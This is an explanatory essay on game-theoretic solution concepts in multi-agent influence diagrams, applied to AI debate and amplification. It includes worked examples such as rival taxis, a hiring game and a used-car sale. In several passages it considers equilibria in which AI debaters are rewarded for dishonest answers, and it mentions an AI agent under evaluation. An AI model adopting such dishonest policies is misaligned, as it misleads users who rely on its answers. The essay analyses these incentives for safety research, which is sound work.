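# Equilibrium selection in influence diagrams of AI debate and amplification

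## Influence diagrams, games and solution concepts

Debate and amplification are two proposals for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. In debate, two systems argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. In amplification, a system learns from answers that a person assembles with the help of earlier, weaker systems. Researchers in AI safety often draw such training schemes as influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what an AI system controls, what it can see when it decides, and what earns it reward. The diagrams help researchers work out what a scheme rewards before anyone builds it. This matters because training schemes "often shape incentives in subtle and surprising ways", as Everitt, Carey and colleagues write in a summary of their work on these diagrams.

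With one agent in the diagram, we can work out what a scheme rewards by finding the policies that maximise the agent's expected reward and looking at what they do. With two debaters, the best policy for each depends on the other's policy, so we can't say what debate rewards without first specifying which combinations of policies count as rational play. A rule that specifies this is called a solution concept. Game theory has many solution concepts, which sometimes give different results, and a single concept often allows several outcomes in the same game. The claim that debate rewards honesty therefore means that honesty wins under a particular solution concept, either in every equilibrium that concept allows or only in some of them.

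### The two schemes

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain the need for it with the example of asking an AI system what people should do now to have a healthy climate in a hundred years. People could follow the system's advice and wait a hundred years to reward it, but that is too slow for training, and harmful if the advice is bad. In debate, two question-answering systems each propose an answer and argue that it is better than the other's. The user reads the arguments and rewards only the system that is more convincing. Each system therefore has a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer, and the user can give the reward immediately. Everitt and colleagues point out that this set-up does not guarantee that the winning answer is correct.

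Christiano and Amodei also helped develop amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification in full, with Buck Shlegeris in 2018. It starts from a question too hard for the user to answer alone. Existing systems, weaker than the one in training, answer a set of simpler questions, and the user combines their answers into a guess at the answer to the hard one. A new system then learns to produce that guess directly, as if it were the correct answer. Once trained, it becomes the assistant for the next round, in which a more powerful system learns from what the user and the assistant work out together. Everitt and colleagues count only the newest system as an agent and treat its predecessors as part of the process that produces the training answers, but amplification is also a game if each system is counted as a player.

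### Nodes, links and policies

An influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, with three kinds of node. A chance node represents something that no agent chooses, and its value follows a probability distribution that depends on the node's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). A decision node, usually drawn as a square, represents a choice. A utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, holds a number that some agent wants to be large. Arrows into chance and utility nodes represent influence. Arrows into a decision node are information links, and the agent making that decision sees only the nodes that link to it.

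*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of single-agent analysis. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their application forms. The applicant's information is a chance node, the prediction is a decision node, and accuracy is the utility node. Suppose the information is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model scores 1 when its prediction matches and 0 otherwise. The optimal policy is to predict 0 on seeing 0 and 1 on seeing 1, which gives an expected utility of 1. Without the information link, the model could only guess, and its expected utility would drop to one half. In this example, the diagram, the numbers and the assumption that the policy is optimal are enough to determine the expected utility.

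An agent's decision rule at a node gives a probability for each option in each situation that the agent might see there. Its policy is the collection of its decision rules. A pure policy never randomises, while a mixed one may. Once every decision node has a rule, no open choices remain and the diagram turns into an ordinary probabilistic model, in which the probability of a complete outcome is a product with one factor per node:

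Pr(outcome) = ∏ Pr(value of node | values of its parents)

The factor for a decision node comes from the policy, and the factor for any other node is part of the model. These probabilities determine uᵢ(π), the expected total of agent i's utility nodes when the agents play the combination of policies π. Every solution concept below compares values of uᵢ(π).

Everitt and colleagues treat a trained network as an agent with a utility, though they call the utility "a kind of fiction". The network receives no reward after training, but it still acts as if it were pursuing the reward it had in training. They defend the agent view because it predicts behaviour well, but they concede that it leaves out bounded rationality and an imperfect system's weakness to adversarial inputs. These omissions matter here because solution concepts describe what fully competent optimisers would do. Whether training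 produces such optimisers, and which equilibrium it leads them to, are separate questions.

### From one agent to several

Koller and Milch (2003), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended influence diagrams to several agents with a small change to the graph. Each decision node and each utility node belongs to a particular agent, while chance nodes belong to none. A modeller drawing a diagram of debate must therefore decide how to represent the judge. The judge is a chance node if it follows a given rule, but needs a decision node and a utility node if it picks verdicts to serve some goal.

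The older way to draw a game is as a tree, with a branch for every possible history. Trees grow quickly and hide which variables depend on which. Koller and Milch wanted a diagram that shows these dependencies, and they used it to define strategic relevance. One decision is strategically relevant to another if an agent has to know the decision rule used at the first to choose the best rule at the second. Relevance can run in only one direction. For example, a player who sees an opponent's move before replying doesn't need to know the policy behind it, but the opponent's best move depends on how the player will reply.

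*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) separates the diagram, which is only the graph, from the model, which adds the probabilities and payoffs. This matters for claims about safety schemes because the graph shows who could have a reason to care about what, but finding the equilibria normally requires the probabilities and payoffs too.

### The solution concepts

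We write πᵢ for agent i's policy, π₋ᵢ for the other agents' policies, and πᵢ′ for another policy available to agent i.

**Nash equilibrium.** No agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs:

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every πᵢ′

In an equilibrium, every policy is a best response to the rest. In an approximate equilibrium, an agent can gain at most a small amount ε by deviating. A diagram may have no equilibrium if agents can forget what they knew. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium to exist. The condition holds in particular whenever each agent, at each of its decisions, still has access to everything it saw and did at its earlier ones.

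The definition has a gap because it evaluates an agent's whole plan only from the start of the game, so an agent loses nothing by planning a foolish action for a situation that never arises. Such a plan can still affect the outcome, since the other agents may avoid that situation because of it.

**Subgame-perfect equilibrium.** Reinhard Selten's remedy was to demand a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that players could solve separately:

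uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ | g) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ | g) for every subgame g, every agent i in it and every πᵢ′

In a game tree, a subgame is a branch that does not split any player's information set. Hammond and colleagues extended the idea to influence diagrams, where a subgame is a set of nodes that includes every node on a directed path between two of its members and every node whose rule or distribution could matter for optimising the decisions inside. Each way of fixing the nodes outside the set gives a separate copy of the subgame to solve.

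An influence diagram can contain more subgames than the matching game tree. Suppose a player does not observe some random event, and the event does not affect that player's payoff. In the tree, the player's uncertainty links the branches, so no branch is a subgame on its own. In the diagram, the player's decision and utility can be separated from the rest and form a subgame. Subgame perfection can therefore be slightly stricter in the diagram than in the tree. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram is also one in the tree, but the converse can fail. Hammond and colleagues proved that Nash and trembling-hand perfect equilibria carry over in both directions.

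**Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.** Some games have no parts that one could solve separately, and subgame perfection then adds nothing to Nash. Selten's later idea was to let the players make mistakes. His device, as *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) describes it, is a perturbed game that puts a lower bound on the probability of every action. Let G(εᵏ) be the game in which each action must have at least the minimum probability listed for it in εᵏ. Then π is trembling-hand perfect if there is some sequence with

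π = lim πᵏ, where πᵏ is a Nash equilibrium of G(εᵏ) and εᵏ → 0

Because every action now has a positive probability, so does every reachable situation, and planning carelessly for any of these situations lowers a player's expected payoff. The equilibrium must be the limit of sensible play as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

**Stackelberg equilibrium.** The concepts so far treat the players' policies as chosen side by side. Here one player, the leader, fixes a policy first, and the other, the follower, learns it and responds as well as possible. With the leader as player 1 and b(π₁) as the follower's best response to π₁, the leader's policy satisfies

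u₁(π₁, b(π₁)) ≥ u₁(π₁′, b(π₁′)) for every π₁′

The leader chooses its policy first, where a policy is the full rule for what to do in each situation. This order is separate from the order in which the players speak or move, and the taxi game below shows how much the two can differ. If the follower has several best responses, the definition also needs a rule for breaking ties.

**Dominant strategy.** A policy is dominant if it does at least as well as any other against anything the opponents might do:

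uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every πᵢ′ and every π₋ᵢ

This is the same inequality as for a Nash equilibrium, but it must hold for all policies π₋ᵢ that the opponents could play, not only the ones they actually play. This condition is much stronger, and in most interesting games at least one player has no policy that satisfies it. A player who has one does not need to predict what the opponents will do.

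That last property is valuable because equilibrium reasoning normally assumes that the players understand the game in the same way and know each other to be rational. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, extend the diagrams to agents who start from different beliefs. They find that the classical solution concepts are often unrealistic in that setting and propose one based on repeated best responses instead. Their running example, an AI agent undergoing evaluation, is plausible.

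Much of the disagreement between solution concepts disappears in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In finite two-player zero-sum games where players remember their own earlier moves, all Nash equilibria give the same payoffs, and a leader who may randomise gets the same payoff as in a Nash equilibrium. This is partly reassuring for a debate in which two rivals compete for a single prize, but equilibria with equal payoffs can still produce different answers. If two answers would persuade the judge equally well, the debaters may be indifferent between the equilibria even though the user strongly prefers one.

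### Two taxis and an empty threat

Hammond and colleagues illustrate subgame perfection with two autonomous taxis from rival companies. The taxis drive along a road with an expensive hotel and a cheap one next to each other. Taxi 1 chooses where to stop, and taxi 2 sees that choice before making its own. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for the same guests. Each cell lists taxi 1's payoff first.

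| | Taxi 2 at the expensive hotel | Taxi 2 at the cheap hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi 1 at the expensive hotel** | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Taxi 1 at the cheap hotel** | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

Taxi 2 has four pure policies, because a policy must specify a hotel for each choice that taxi 1 might make. The equilibria therefore can't be read directly from this table. The next table shows all four policies, with the Nash equilibria in bold.

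| | Always expensive | Always cheap | Whichever hotel is free | Follow taxi 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxi 1 at the expensive hotel** | 2, 2 | **5, 3** | **5, 3** | 2, 2 |
| **Taxi 1 at the cheap hotel** | **3, 5** | 1, 1 | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

In the bottom left cell, taxi 2 plans to stop at the expensive hotel whatever happens. Taxi 1 therefore goes to the cheap hotel, where it gets 3 rather than the 2 it would get at the expensive one. Taxi 2 then gets 5, its highest possible payoff. Neither taxi gains by changing its policy alone, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

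This equilibrium, however, rests on an empty threat. If taxi 1 went to the expensive hotel anyway, taxi 2 would get 2 by carrying out its plan and 3 by taking the unoccupied hotel, so it would take the unoccupied hotel. In the diagram, this choice is a subgame made up of taxi 2's decision and utility, with one copy for each hotel that taxi 1 might have picked. Taxi 2's plan is not optimal in the copy where taxi 1 picked the expensive hotel, so subgame perfection rules the equilibrium out. Taxi 1 has no reason to try the expensive hotel as long as taxi 2 would carry out the threat with a probability of at least two thirds. There is therefore a range of mixed Nash equilibria around this one, and subgame perfection removes them all.

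"Always cheap" fails for a similar reason. If taxi 1 went to the cheap hotel, taxi 2 would follow it there and get 1 instead of the 5 available at the expensive hotel. This mistake doesn't change the outcome, because taxi 1 never goes to the cheap hotel. The remaining policy, "whichever hotel is free", is the best reply in both copies of the subgame. Taxi 1 then takes the expensive hotel, and the payoffs are 5 and 3. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Allowing for trembles selects the same equilibrium, because if taxi 1 sometimes stops at the wrong hotel by accident, taxi 2 needs a sensible reply to both choices.

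The same table also shows why the order of commitment matters separately from the order of moves. If taxi 2's company installs its software first, publishes it and cannot change it afterwards, taxi 2 commits to its policy before taxi 1 chooses, even though it still stops second. Taxi 2's best commitment is "always expensive". Knowing this, taxi 1 goes to the cheap hotel, and the payoffs are 3 and 5. This is the equilibrium that subgame perfection ruled out as an empty threat, but it is the Stackelberg outcome with taxi 2 as leader because commitment makes the threat credible. With taxi 1 as leader, the payoffs go back to 5 and 3. Only the order of commitment differs between the two cases, while the payoff table, the taxis' information and the order in which they stop remain the same.

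The policy "whichever hotel is free" is a dominant strategy for taxi 2, since no other policy beats it against either choice by taxi 1. Yet as leader, taxi 2 earns 5 by committing to a different policy, where the dominant strategy would bring 3. This is possible because dominance compares policies while holding the opponent's choice constant, and a leader's commitment changes that choice. Taxi 1 has no dominant strategy, because the expensive hotel is better against three of taxi 2's policies and worse against "always expensive".

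Which analysis applies to a training scheme depends on whose policy adapts to whose, as well as on whether the second debater sees the first debater's argument.

### What trembles remove

In the second example from Hammond and colleagues, two governments' security agencies each let an algorithm decide whether to launch a cyber-attack on the other. Neither algorithm observes the other's decision before making its own.

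| | Agency 2 attacks | Agency 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Agency 1 attacks** | −2, −2 | 0, −4 |
| **Agency 1 holds back** | −4, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria. In one, both agencies attack and get −2 each, and either would get −4 if it alone held back. In the other, both hold back and get 0 each, and either would still get 0 if it alone attacked, so this equilibrium is only weak. Subgame perfection rules out neither equilibrium, because each agency's best decision depends on the other's decision rule and the game therefore has no smaller part that can be solved first.

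Now suppose each agency attacks by mistake with a small probability ε. Against an opponent that otherwise holds back, attacking has an expected payoff of −2ε and holding back has −4ε. Attacking is better for any ε above zero, so mutual peace is not trembling-hand perfect, and mutual attack is the only equilibrium that is. Attacking weakly dominates holding back because it does better against an attacker and equally well against an agency that holds back. In two-player games, no trembling-hand perfect equilibrium includes a weakly dominated policy.

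So trembles removed the equilibrium that both players prefer. Trembling-hand perfection discards fragile equilibria, even when their outcomes are good. This worry also applies to AI training, because learning systems produce plenty of noise. If honest answers are an equilibrium only because a debater would lose nothing by honesty, a little noise in the opponent's behaviour may be enough to make dishonesty the better choice.

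The Stackelberg outcome of this game depends on how the follower breaks ties. If agency 1 leads and commits to holding back, agency 2 gets 0 whether or not it attacks. If agency 2 breaks the tie in agency 1's favour, both hold back and agency 1 gets 0. If agency 2 would attack instead, agency 1 would get −4, so it does better to commit to attacking, which gives it −2 and leads to war.

### What the software computes

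PyCID is an open-source Python library for these diagrams. It computes optimal policies for diagrams with one agent. For diagrams with several agents, the version that Fox and colleagues presented in 2021 found pure Nash and pure subgame-perfect equilibria. On the taxi game, it returned the three pure Nash equilibria and the single subgame-perfect one. Its subgame method works backwards, much as above. It first solves the subgames that depend on no others, then treats the solved decisions as chance nodes and moves outwards until no decisions remain. A later version added mixed Nash and mixed subgame-perfect equilibria for any number of players, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid*.

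The page documenting version 0.8.2 of the Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* describes no solver for trembling-hand perfect or Stackelberg equilibria. Computational difficulty does not fully explain the lack of a trembling-hand solver. *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* reports that Farina, Gatti and Sandholm published a polynomial-time method in 2018 for computing refinements of Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Stackelberg equilibria with pure commitments can be found by redrawing the diagram. The modeller gives the leader a single opening decision whose options are its complete policies, adds an information link from that decision to the follower, and looks for subgame-perfect equilibria of the new game. In the taxi example, the options in the opening decision are the four policies of the second table, and taxi 1 then chooses a hotel. The number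 of options grows very quickly with the number of situations a policy has to cover, so this method is practical for little beyond toy games.

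## A hiring game with several equilibria, and what a causal claim means in it

The taxi game had several Nash equilibria, but subgame perfection left only one. In many games no standard refinement singles out one equilibrium, so a claim such as "the agent gains by seeing X" can be true in one equilibrium and false in another. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond and colleagues propose a way to state such claims precisely and illustrate it with a hiring game small enough to solve by hand.

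### The game and its equilibria

A worker is either hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and knows which. The worker decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system then sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and offers a job or rejects the application.

A job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker and loses 2 by hiring a lazy one. It loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker and nothing by rejecting a lazy one. A degree doesn't make anyone more productive in this game, so it matters to the firm only as a sign of temperament.

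Let q be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given the information the system has. Hiring gives the firm an average payoff of 3q − 2(1 − q) = 5q − 2, and rejecting gives −q, so hiring is better whenever q is above one third. Without any information, q is one half, so the firm would hire everyone.

The game has three families of Nash equilibria.

| | Worker's policy | Hiring system's policy | Worker's expected utility |
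|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody studies** | Never go to university | Hire non-graduates; hire a graduate with any probability from 0 to 1 | 5 |
| **Some study** | Go with probability ½ if hard-working, never if lazy | Hire graduates; hire a non-graduate with probability ⅘ | 4 |
| **Everybody studies** | Always go to university | Hire graduates; hire a non-graduate with any probability from 0 to ⅗ | 3.5 |

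In the equilibrium where nobody studies, everyone gets a job anyway, so a degree would only add a cost. In the one where everybody studies, the system would hire non-graduates so rarely that even a lazy worker, who gets 3 with a degree, can't do better without one. In the one where some study, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and a four-fifths chance of 5, also worth 4, without one. One third of the non-graduates are then hard-working, which makes the system indifferent between hiring and rejecting them.

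The firm gets 0.5 in all of these equilibria. The refinements described earlier don't rule any of them out. Subgame perfection has no effect, for the same reason as in the cyber-attack game. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't help because whether the system should hire someone who goes to university by mistake depends on whether lazy or hard workers make that mistake more often, and the definition allows either.

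### Answers that are sets

Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question that conditions on an observation as the set of values it takes across all equilibria consistent with that observation. Take the worker's expected utility, given that the worker went to university. The equilibria in which nobody goes to university are excluded, because the observation has probability zero in them. The expected utility is 4 in the equilibria where only hard workers go and 3.5 in those where everybody goes, so the answer is the set {3.5, 4}.

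Learning the worker's whole policy narrows the answer further than seeing one action does. If we know that the worker would go to university whatever their temperament, only the equilibria in which everybody studies remain, and the answer is {3.5}.

When a game has several equilibria, we need to specify whether a claim about incentives holds in at least one of them or in all of them. The claim that temperament affects whether the worker studies is true in at least one equilibrium of the hiring game, but not in all. The claim that the worker's expected payoff is at least 3.5 is true in all of them. A promise that a training scheme rewards honesty needs to hold in every equilibrium, but one dishonest equilibrium is enough to justify a warning.

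Averaging the set into one number with equal weights on the three families would give the worker about 4.17, but nothing in the game supports equal weights. Hammond and colleagues allow a probability distribution over policies, but whoever supplies it is making an extra assumption about which equilibrium the agents reach. Software can also introduce such an assumption without anyone noticing. According to *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014), exact algorithms for solving multi-agent diagrams pick one equilibrium arbitrarily when there are several.

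### Diagrams that include the policies

An ordinary influence diagram shows how the variables in a game depend on one another. A mechanised diagram also shows how the agents' policies depend on one another. It gives every node an extra parent, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a decision node is its decision rule, and the mechanism of a chance or utility node holds its probabilities or payoffs. Arrows run into each decision-rule node from the mechanisms that the agent considers when choosing that rule.

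In the hiring game, one arrow runs from the hiring system's rule to the worker's rule, because a degree is worth its cost only if it improves the chance of a job. A second arrow runs from the worker's rule back to the hiring system's rule, because a degree is evidence of temperament only if hard workers are more likely to get one. The two arrows form a cycle, which an ordinary influence diagram does not allow.

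The mechanised diagram also comes with a rationality relation for each decision. Given the values of the other mechanisms, the relation lists the decision rules that count as rational. It has to list a set, because several rules may be equally good. For an agent i that plays best responses, the relation at decision D is

r_D = the set of rules π_D that maximise uᵢ(π_D, π₋D)

where π₋D stands for the rules at all the other decisions. A combination of policies is a rational outcome if it satisfies every relation at once. When each agent has only one decision, as in the hiring game, the rational outcomes under this relation are exactly the Nash equilibria.

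A modeller can change the solution concept by changing the relation. The relation can require a best response in every subgame that contains the decision, allow any rule that comes within ε of the best one, or describe an agent that acts at random. This makes the solution concept part of the model, where readers can see and question it. The model still assumes that all agents know the game's probabilities and payoffs. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that finite games between agents who start from different beliefs still have a Nash equilibrium if the agents have perfect recall.

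### Interventions before and after the agents choose

Suppose the government sends everyone to university. The effect depends on whether the firm knows about this before it sets up its hiring system.

If the firm doesn't know, the system keeps the rule it already had. Hammond and colleagues call this a post-policy intervention. In the equilibria where some or all workers study, the system hires graduates, and the worker expects 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the equilibria where nobody studies, the system never encounters a graduate, so it may hire one with any probability q, and the worker expects 5q − 1.5, which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list only the two end points, but their description of the equilibria allows every value in between.

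If the firm does know about the intervention, the intervention is pre-policy, and the firm can adapt. Half of all graduates are now hard-working, so the firm's best response is to hire them, and the worker's expected payoff is exactly 3.5. In the mechanised diagram, a post-policy intervention fixes the worker's decision node, while a pre-policy one fixes the decision-rule node above it. Only the pre-policy intervention can change the hiring rule, through the arrows between mechanisms.

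A lottery that sends half of all workers to university at random shows the same contrast. If the firm knows about the lottery, it learns nothing from a degree, so the system hires everyone and the worker expects 4.25. If the firm doesn't know, the worker's expected utility can lie anywhere between 1.75 and 4.25. The worker doesn't follow the lottery's rule in any Nash equilibrium, so the set of answers is empty if we treat the rule as an observation, but contains one number if we treat it as an intervention.

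In debate, developers who replace the judge after training make a post-policy change, because the debaters still argue as they learned to argue for the old judge. If the developers retrain the debaters with the new judge, the change is pre-policy.

Suppose we observed one equilibrium and ask what would have happened if the worker had followed a different rule. The answer also depends on how we assume the agents would have responded. We could assume that they would have solved the new game from scratch, or that every rule the change doesn't affect would have stayed the same. Hammond and colleagues mostly use the first assumption because it is simpler, although it can discard what the observation revealed about the agents' policies.

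### The arrows depend on the solution concept

A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of rational rules. The relevance graph keeps only the relevant arrows. Relevance depends on the rationality relation, so the same game can have different relevance graphs under different solution concepts.

We can find the relevant arrows from the graph alone, with a test called d-separation. A path is a chain of linked nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A set of nodes Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

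- The path passes through a node in Z at which its two arrows do not both point inwards.
- The path passes through a node at which both arrows point inwards, and neither that node nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Two nodes are connected given Z if at least one path between them stays open. The test uses the mechanised diagram without the arrows between mechanisms. Let D be a decision, Pa its parents, and U_D those of the agent's own utility nodes that D can affect. The criteria for a mechanism M are as follows:

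- **Subgame-perfect relevance:** M is relevant to the rule at D if and only if M is connected to U_D given D and Pa.
- **Best-response relevance:** M is relevant to the rule at D if and only if the condition above holds, or M is connected to Pa given nothing. (U_D must not be empty.)

"Relevant" here means that M matters for at least some choice of probabilities and payoffs on the same graph.

The two criteria differ on one arrow in the hiring game, which runs from the mechanism for the worker's temperament (the share of hard workers) to the worker's decision rule. The worker observes temperament, so this mechanism is connected to a parent of the decision, and best-response relevance keeps the arrow. But conditioning on temperament blocks the path from the mechanism to the worker's utility, so subgame-perfect relevance drops the arrow.

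Suppose that all workers were hard-working. A worker who only maximises expected utility could then plan anything for the case of being lazy, because that case would never arise, so the set of best responses would grow. A worker whose rule must be optimal for each temperament separately would still have to plan optimally for being lazy, and doesn't need to know how common each temperament is. So anyone who draws an arrow to show what an agent has reason to care about has already chosen a solution concept, even if they don't name it.

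### The order of commitment

The information links in the plain diagram of the hiring game show that the worker moves first, but the diagram doesn't show whose policy is fixed first. As Hammond and colleagues point out, pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what agents know when they choose their rules, not in the order of play.

The arrows between decision rules can express commitment. Suppose the firm publishes its hiring rule and cannot change it. The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's then disappears, and the arrow from the firm's rule to the worker's stays. A new arrow runs from the worker's payoffs to the firm's rule, because the firm now has to know those payoffs to predict how the worker will respond. It could ignore them as long as it took the worker's rule as given. Each rule the firm could publish is a pre-policy intervention on its own decision rule, and the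 firm picks the one with the best result for itself.

The payoffs in the hiring game depend on this order:

| Who commits first | Resulting play | Worker | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Any of the Nash equilibria | 5, 4 or 3.5 | 0.5 |
| The worker | Nobody studies and the system hires everyone | 5 | 0.5 |
| The firm | The system hires all graduates and ⅗ of non-graduates; only hard workers study | 3.5 | 0.9 |

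In the last row, the published rule makes a lazy worker indifferent, since going to university and staying away both give a payoff of 3. If lazy workers would break the tie by studying, the firm can hire slightly more than three fifths of non-graduates and still get almost 0.9. Without commitment, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because once only hard workers study, every non-graduate is lazy and the firm would rather reject them all. As with the taxis, only the order of commitment differs between the rows. That order matters again when the judge of a debate is a player who has to verify a claim.

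### Deleting a link can delete an equilibrium

The number of policies open to an agent grows exponentially with the number of things it observes, so researchers simplify diagrams by deleting information links that the agent doesn't need. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) calls a simplification safe if every Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original. The original game may still have equilibria that the smaller one lacks.

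In their example, a film star and a robot each choose between two restaurants. The star wants the better food but doesn't know which restaurant serves it. The robot knows, but only wants to eat where the star eats. The star sees where the robot goes before choosing. In the equilibrium that both prefer, the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows.

The standard method deletes the link that lets the robot observe the food. Whatever the star's policy, the robot can do equally well without this knowledge, because the star can't observe the food and so can't act on it directly. Without that link, the star learns nothing from the robot's choice, so the method also deletes the star's view of the robot. The star now finds the better food only half the time, assuming that each restaurant is equally likely to have it. The smaller game's equilibria are also equilibria of the original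 game, but they don't include the best one.

The method fails here because it checks only whether the robot needs the information, not whether anyone else benefits when the robot uses it. Milch and Koller suggest a stricter test of whether any agent would care if the robot ignored the information, but they leave its definition to future work. Their own improved algorithm starts with no information links and adds back only those that agents need. It can simplify the game much further, and can lose the same equilibrium. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) describes a related method that substitutes random choices for decisions that an agent has no reason to care about. It too guarantees only that the equilibria it finds belong to the original game.

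An honest AI system could easily be in the robot's position. It may know the right answer but neither gain nor lose by giving it. A modeller who simplifies the diagram before solving it could remove the honest equilibrium and conclude that the scheme never rewards honesty.

### When information makes a player worse off

With a single agent, the value of information is the difference between two maxima:

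value of X = (highest expected utility with the link X → D) − (highest expected utility without it)

The value of observing X can never be negative, because an agent can ignore what it sees. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that, when there is one decision, a graphical test detects exactly where this value can be positive. The test adds a link from X to the decision and checks whether X is connected to the utilities that the decision can affect, given the decision and the agent's other observations. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) extended the result to one agent with several decisions, provided that the agent can choose each decision rule without knowing which rules it used earlier. Their test repeatedly removes links that fail the check, and observing X can be valuable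 if its link remains.

Hammond and colleagues note that in games, the value of information can be negative if other agents know about it. They give no worked example, but a used-car sale shows how this happens. A car is good or bad with equal probability. The owner can keep it or put it up for sale. Keeping it is worth 8 to the owner if the car is good and 0 if it is bad. A private buyer decides whether to buy any car on offer at a price of 7, without seeing the car's quality or the owner's choice. If the buyer decides not to, a dealer pays 5 for a car that is up for sale. A good car is worth 12 to the buyer and a bad one 4.

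If the owner doesn't know the quality, keeping the car is worth 4 on average, so selling is better whatever the buyer does. If the owner knows the quality, keeping a good car and selling a bad one is always better. The table gives the expected payoffs when the owner acts this way, with the owner's payoff first.

| | Buyer takes any car on offer | Buyer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner doesn't know the quality** | **7, 1** | 5, 0 |
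| **Owner knows the quality** | 7.5, −1.5 | **6.5, 0** |

The only Nash equilibrium in each case is in bold. An owner known to be informed gets 6.5, and one known to be uninformed gets 7, so public information is worth −0.5. Ignoring the information wouldn't help the owner, because the buyer would still expect the owner to use it and so would still stay away. If the owner learned the quality in secret, the buyer would keep buying and the owner would get 7.5, so secret information is worth +0.5. In the terms used above, the secret link is a post-policy change and the public one is pre-policy.

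A single-agent test holds the buyer's policy fixed, so it compares payoffs within a column. Information helps the owner in both columns, and the loss occurs only because the buyer changes columns in response. The test can also err in the other direction. It assigns no value to telling the robot about the food, although both players would prefer the equilibrium that depends on that information. A game with several equilibria may not have a single value to compute, because each equilibrium with the link can be compared with each equilibrium without it.

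Two-player zero-sum games are an exception. In a finite zero-sum game with perfect recall, a player's equilibrium payoff is the most that player can guarantee against any opponent. Extra information adds policies without removing any, so this payoff can't fall. A debate in which two systems compete for one prize before a fixed judge is such a game, so being better informed can't lower either debater's equilibrium payoff. The result doesn't cover the user, who isn't a player in the game.

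## Debate before a fixed judge

When the judge of a debate follows a given rule, the debaters play a zero-sum game, so each debater gets the same payoff in every Nash equilibrium. However, these payoffs may not determine which answer will win, which is what the user wants to know.

### The diagram

Everitt and colleagues drew debate as an influence diagram in 2019, with four kinds of node:

- **Q** is the user's question, a chance node.
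- **Aᵢᵏ** is the i-th statement by system k, where k is 1 or 2. Each statement is a decision node.
- **J** is the user's judgment.
- **Rᵏ** is the reward for system k, a utility node.

In debate, each system observes the question and the earlier statements before it speaks. The statements influence the judgment J, which determines both rewards. J belongs to neither system and has no utility node of its own, so it is a chance node and the judge is fixed.

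None of these nodes represents the correct answer. In supervised learning, by contrast, the reward depends on how well the system's answer matches a correct label. In debate, the truth can affect the rewards only through the judge, so a system gains by being honest only if the judge tends to favour honesty. Everitt and colleagues do not specify a solution concept for debate, so their diagram does not determine which policies the systems should end up with.

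### The original case for honesty

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) hoped that in all Nash equilibria, both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. This hope depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question.

In "AI safety via debate", the debaters may give the same answer, and they take turns making short statements. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible exchanges form a huge tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, because each of them would have taken a better branch if there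 were one. Similarly, one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the best opening move.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The range of yes-or-no questions that optimal play can settle grows with the number of statements:

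1. With no debaters, the judge computes H(q) from the question q alone. This covers the class P, the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
2. With one debater, the answer is yes if some statement x makes H(q, x) = 1. This covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check.
3. With two debaters, the answer is yes if Alice has some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 whatever reply y Bob gives.
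4. Each further turn adds another "some" or "whatever". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

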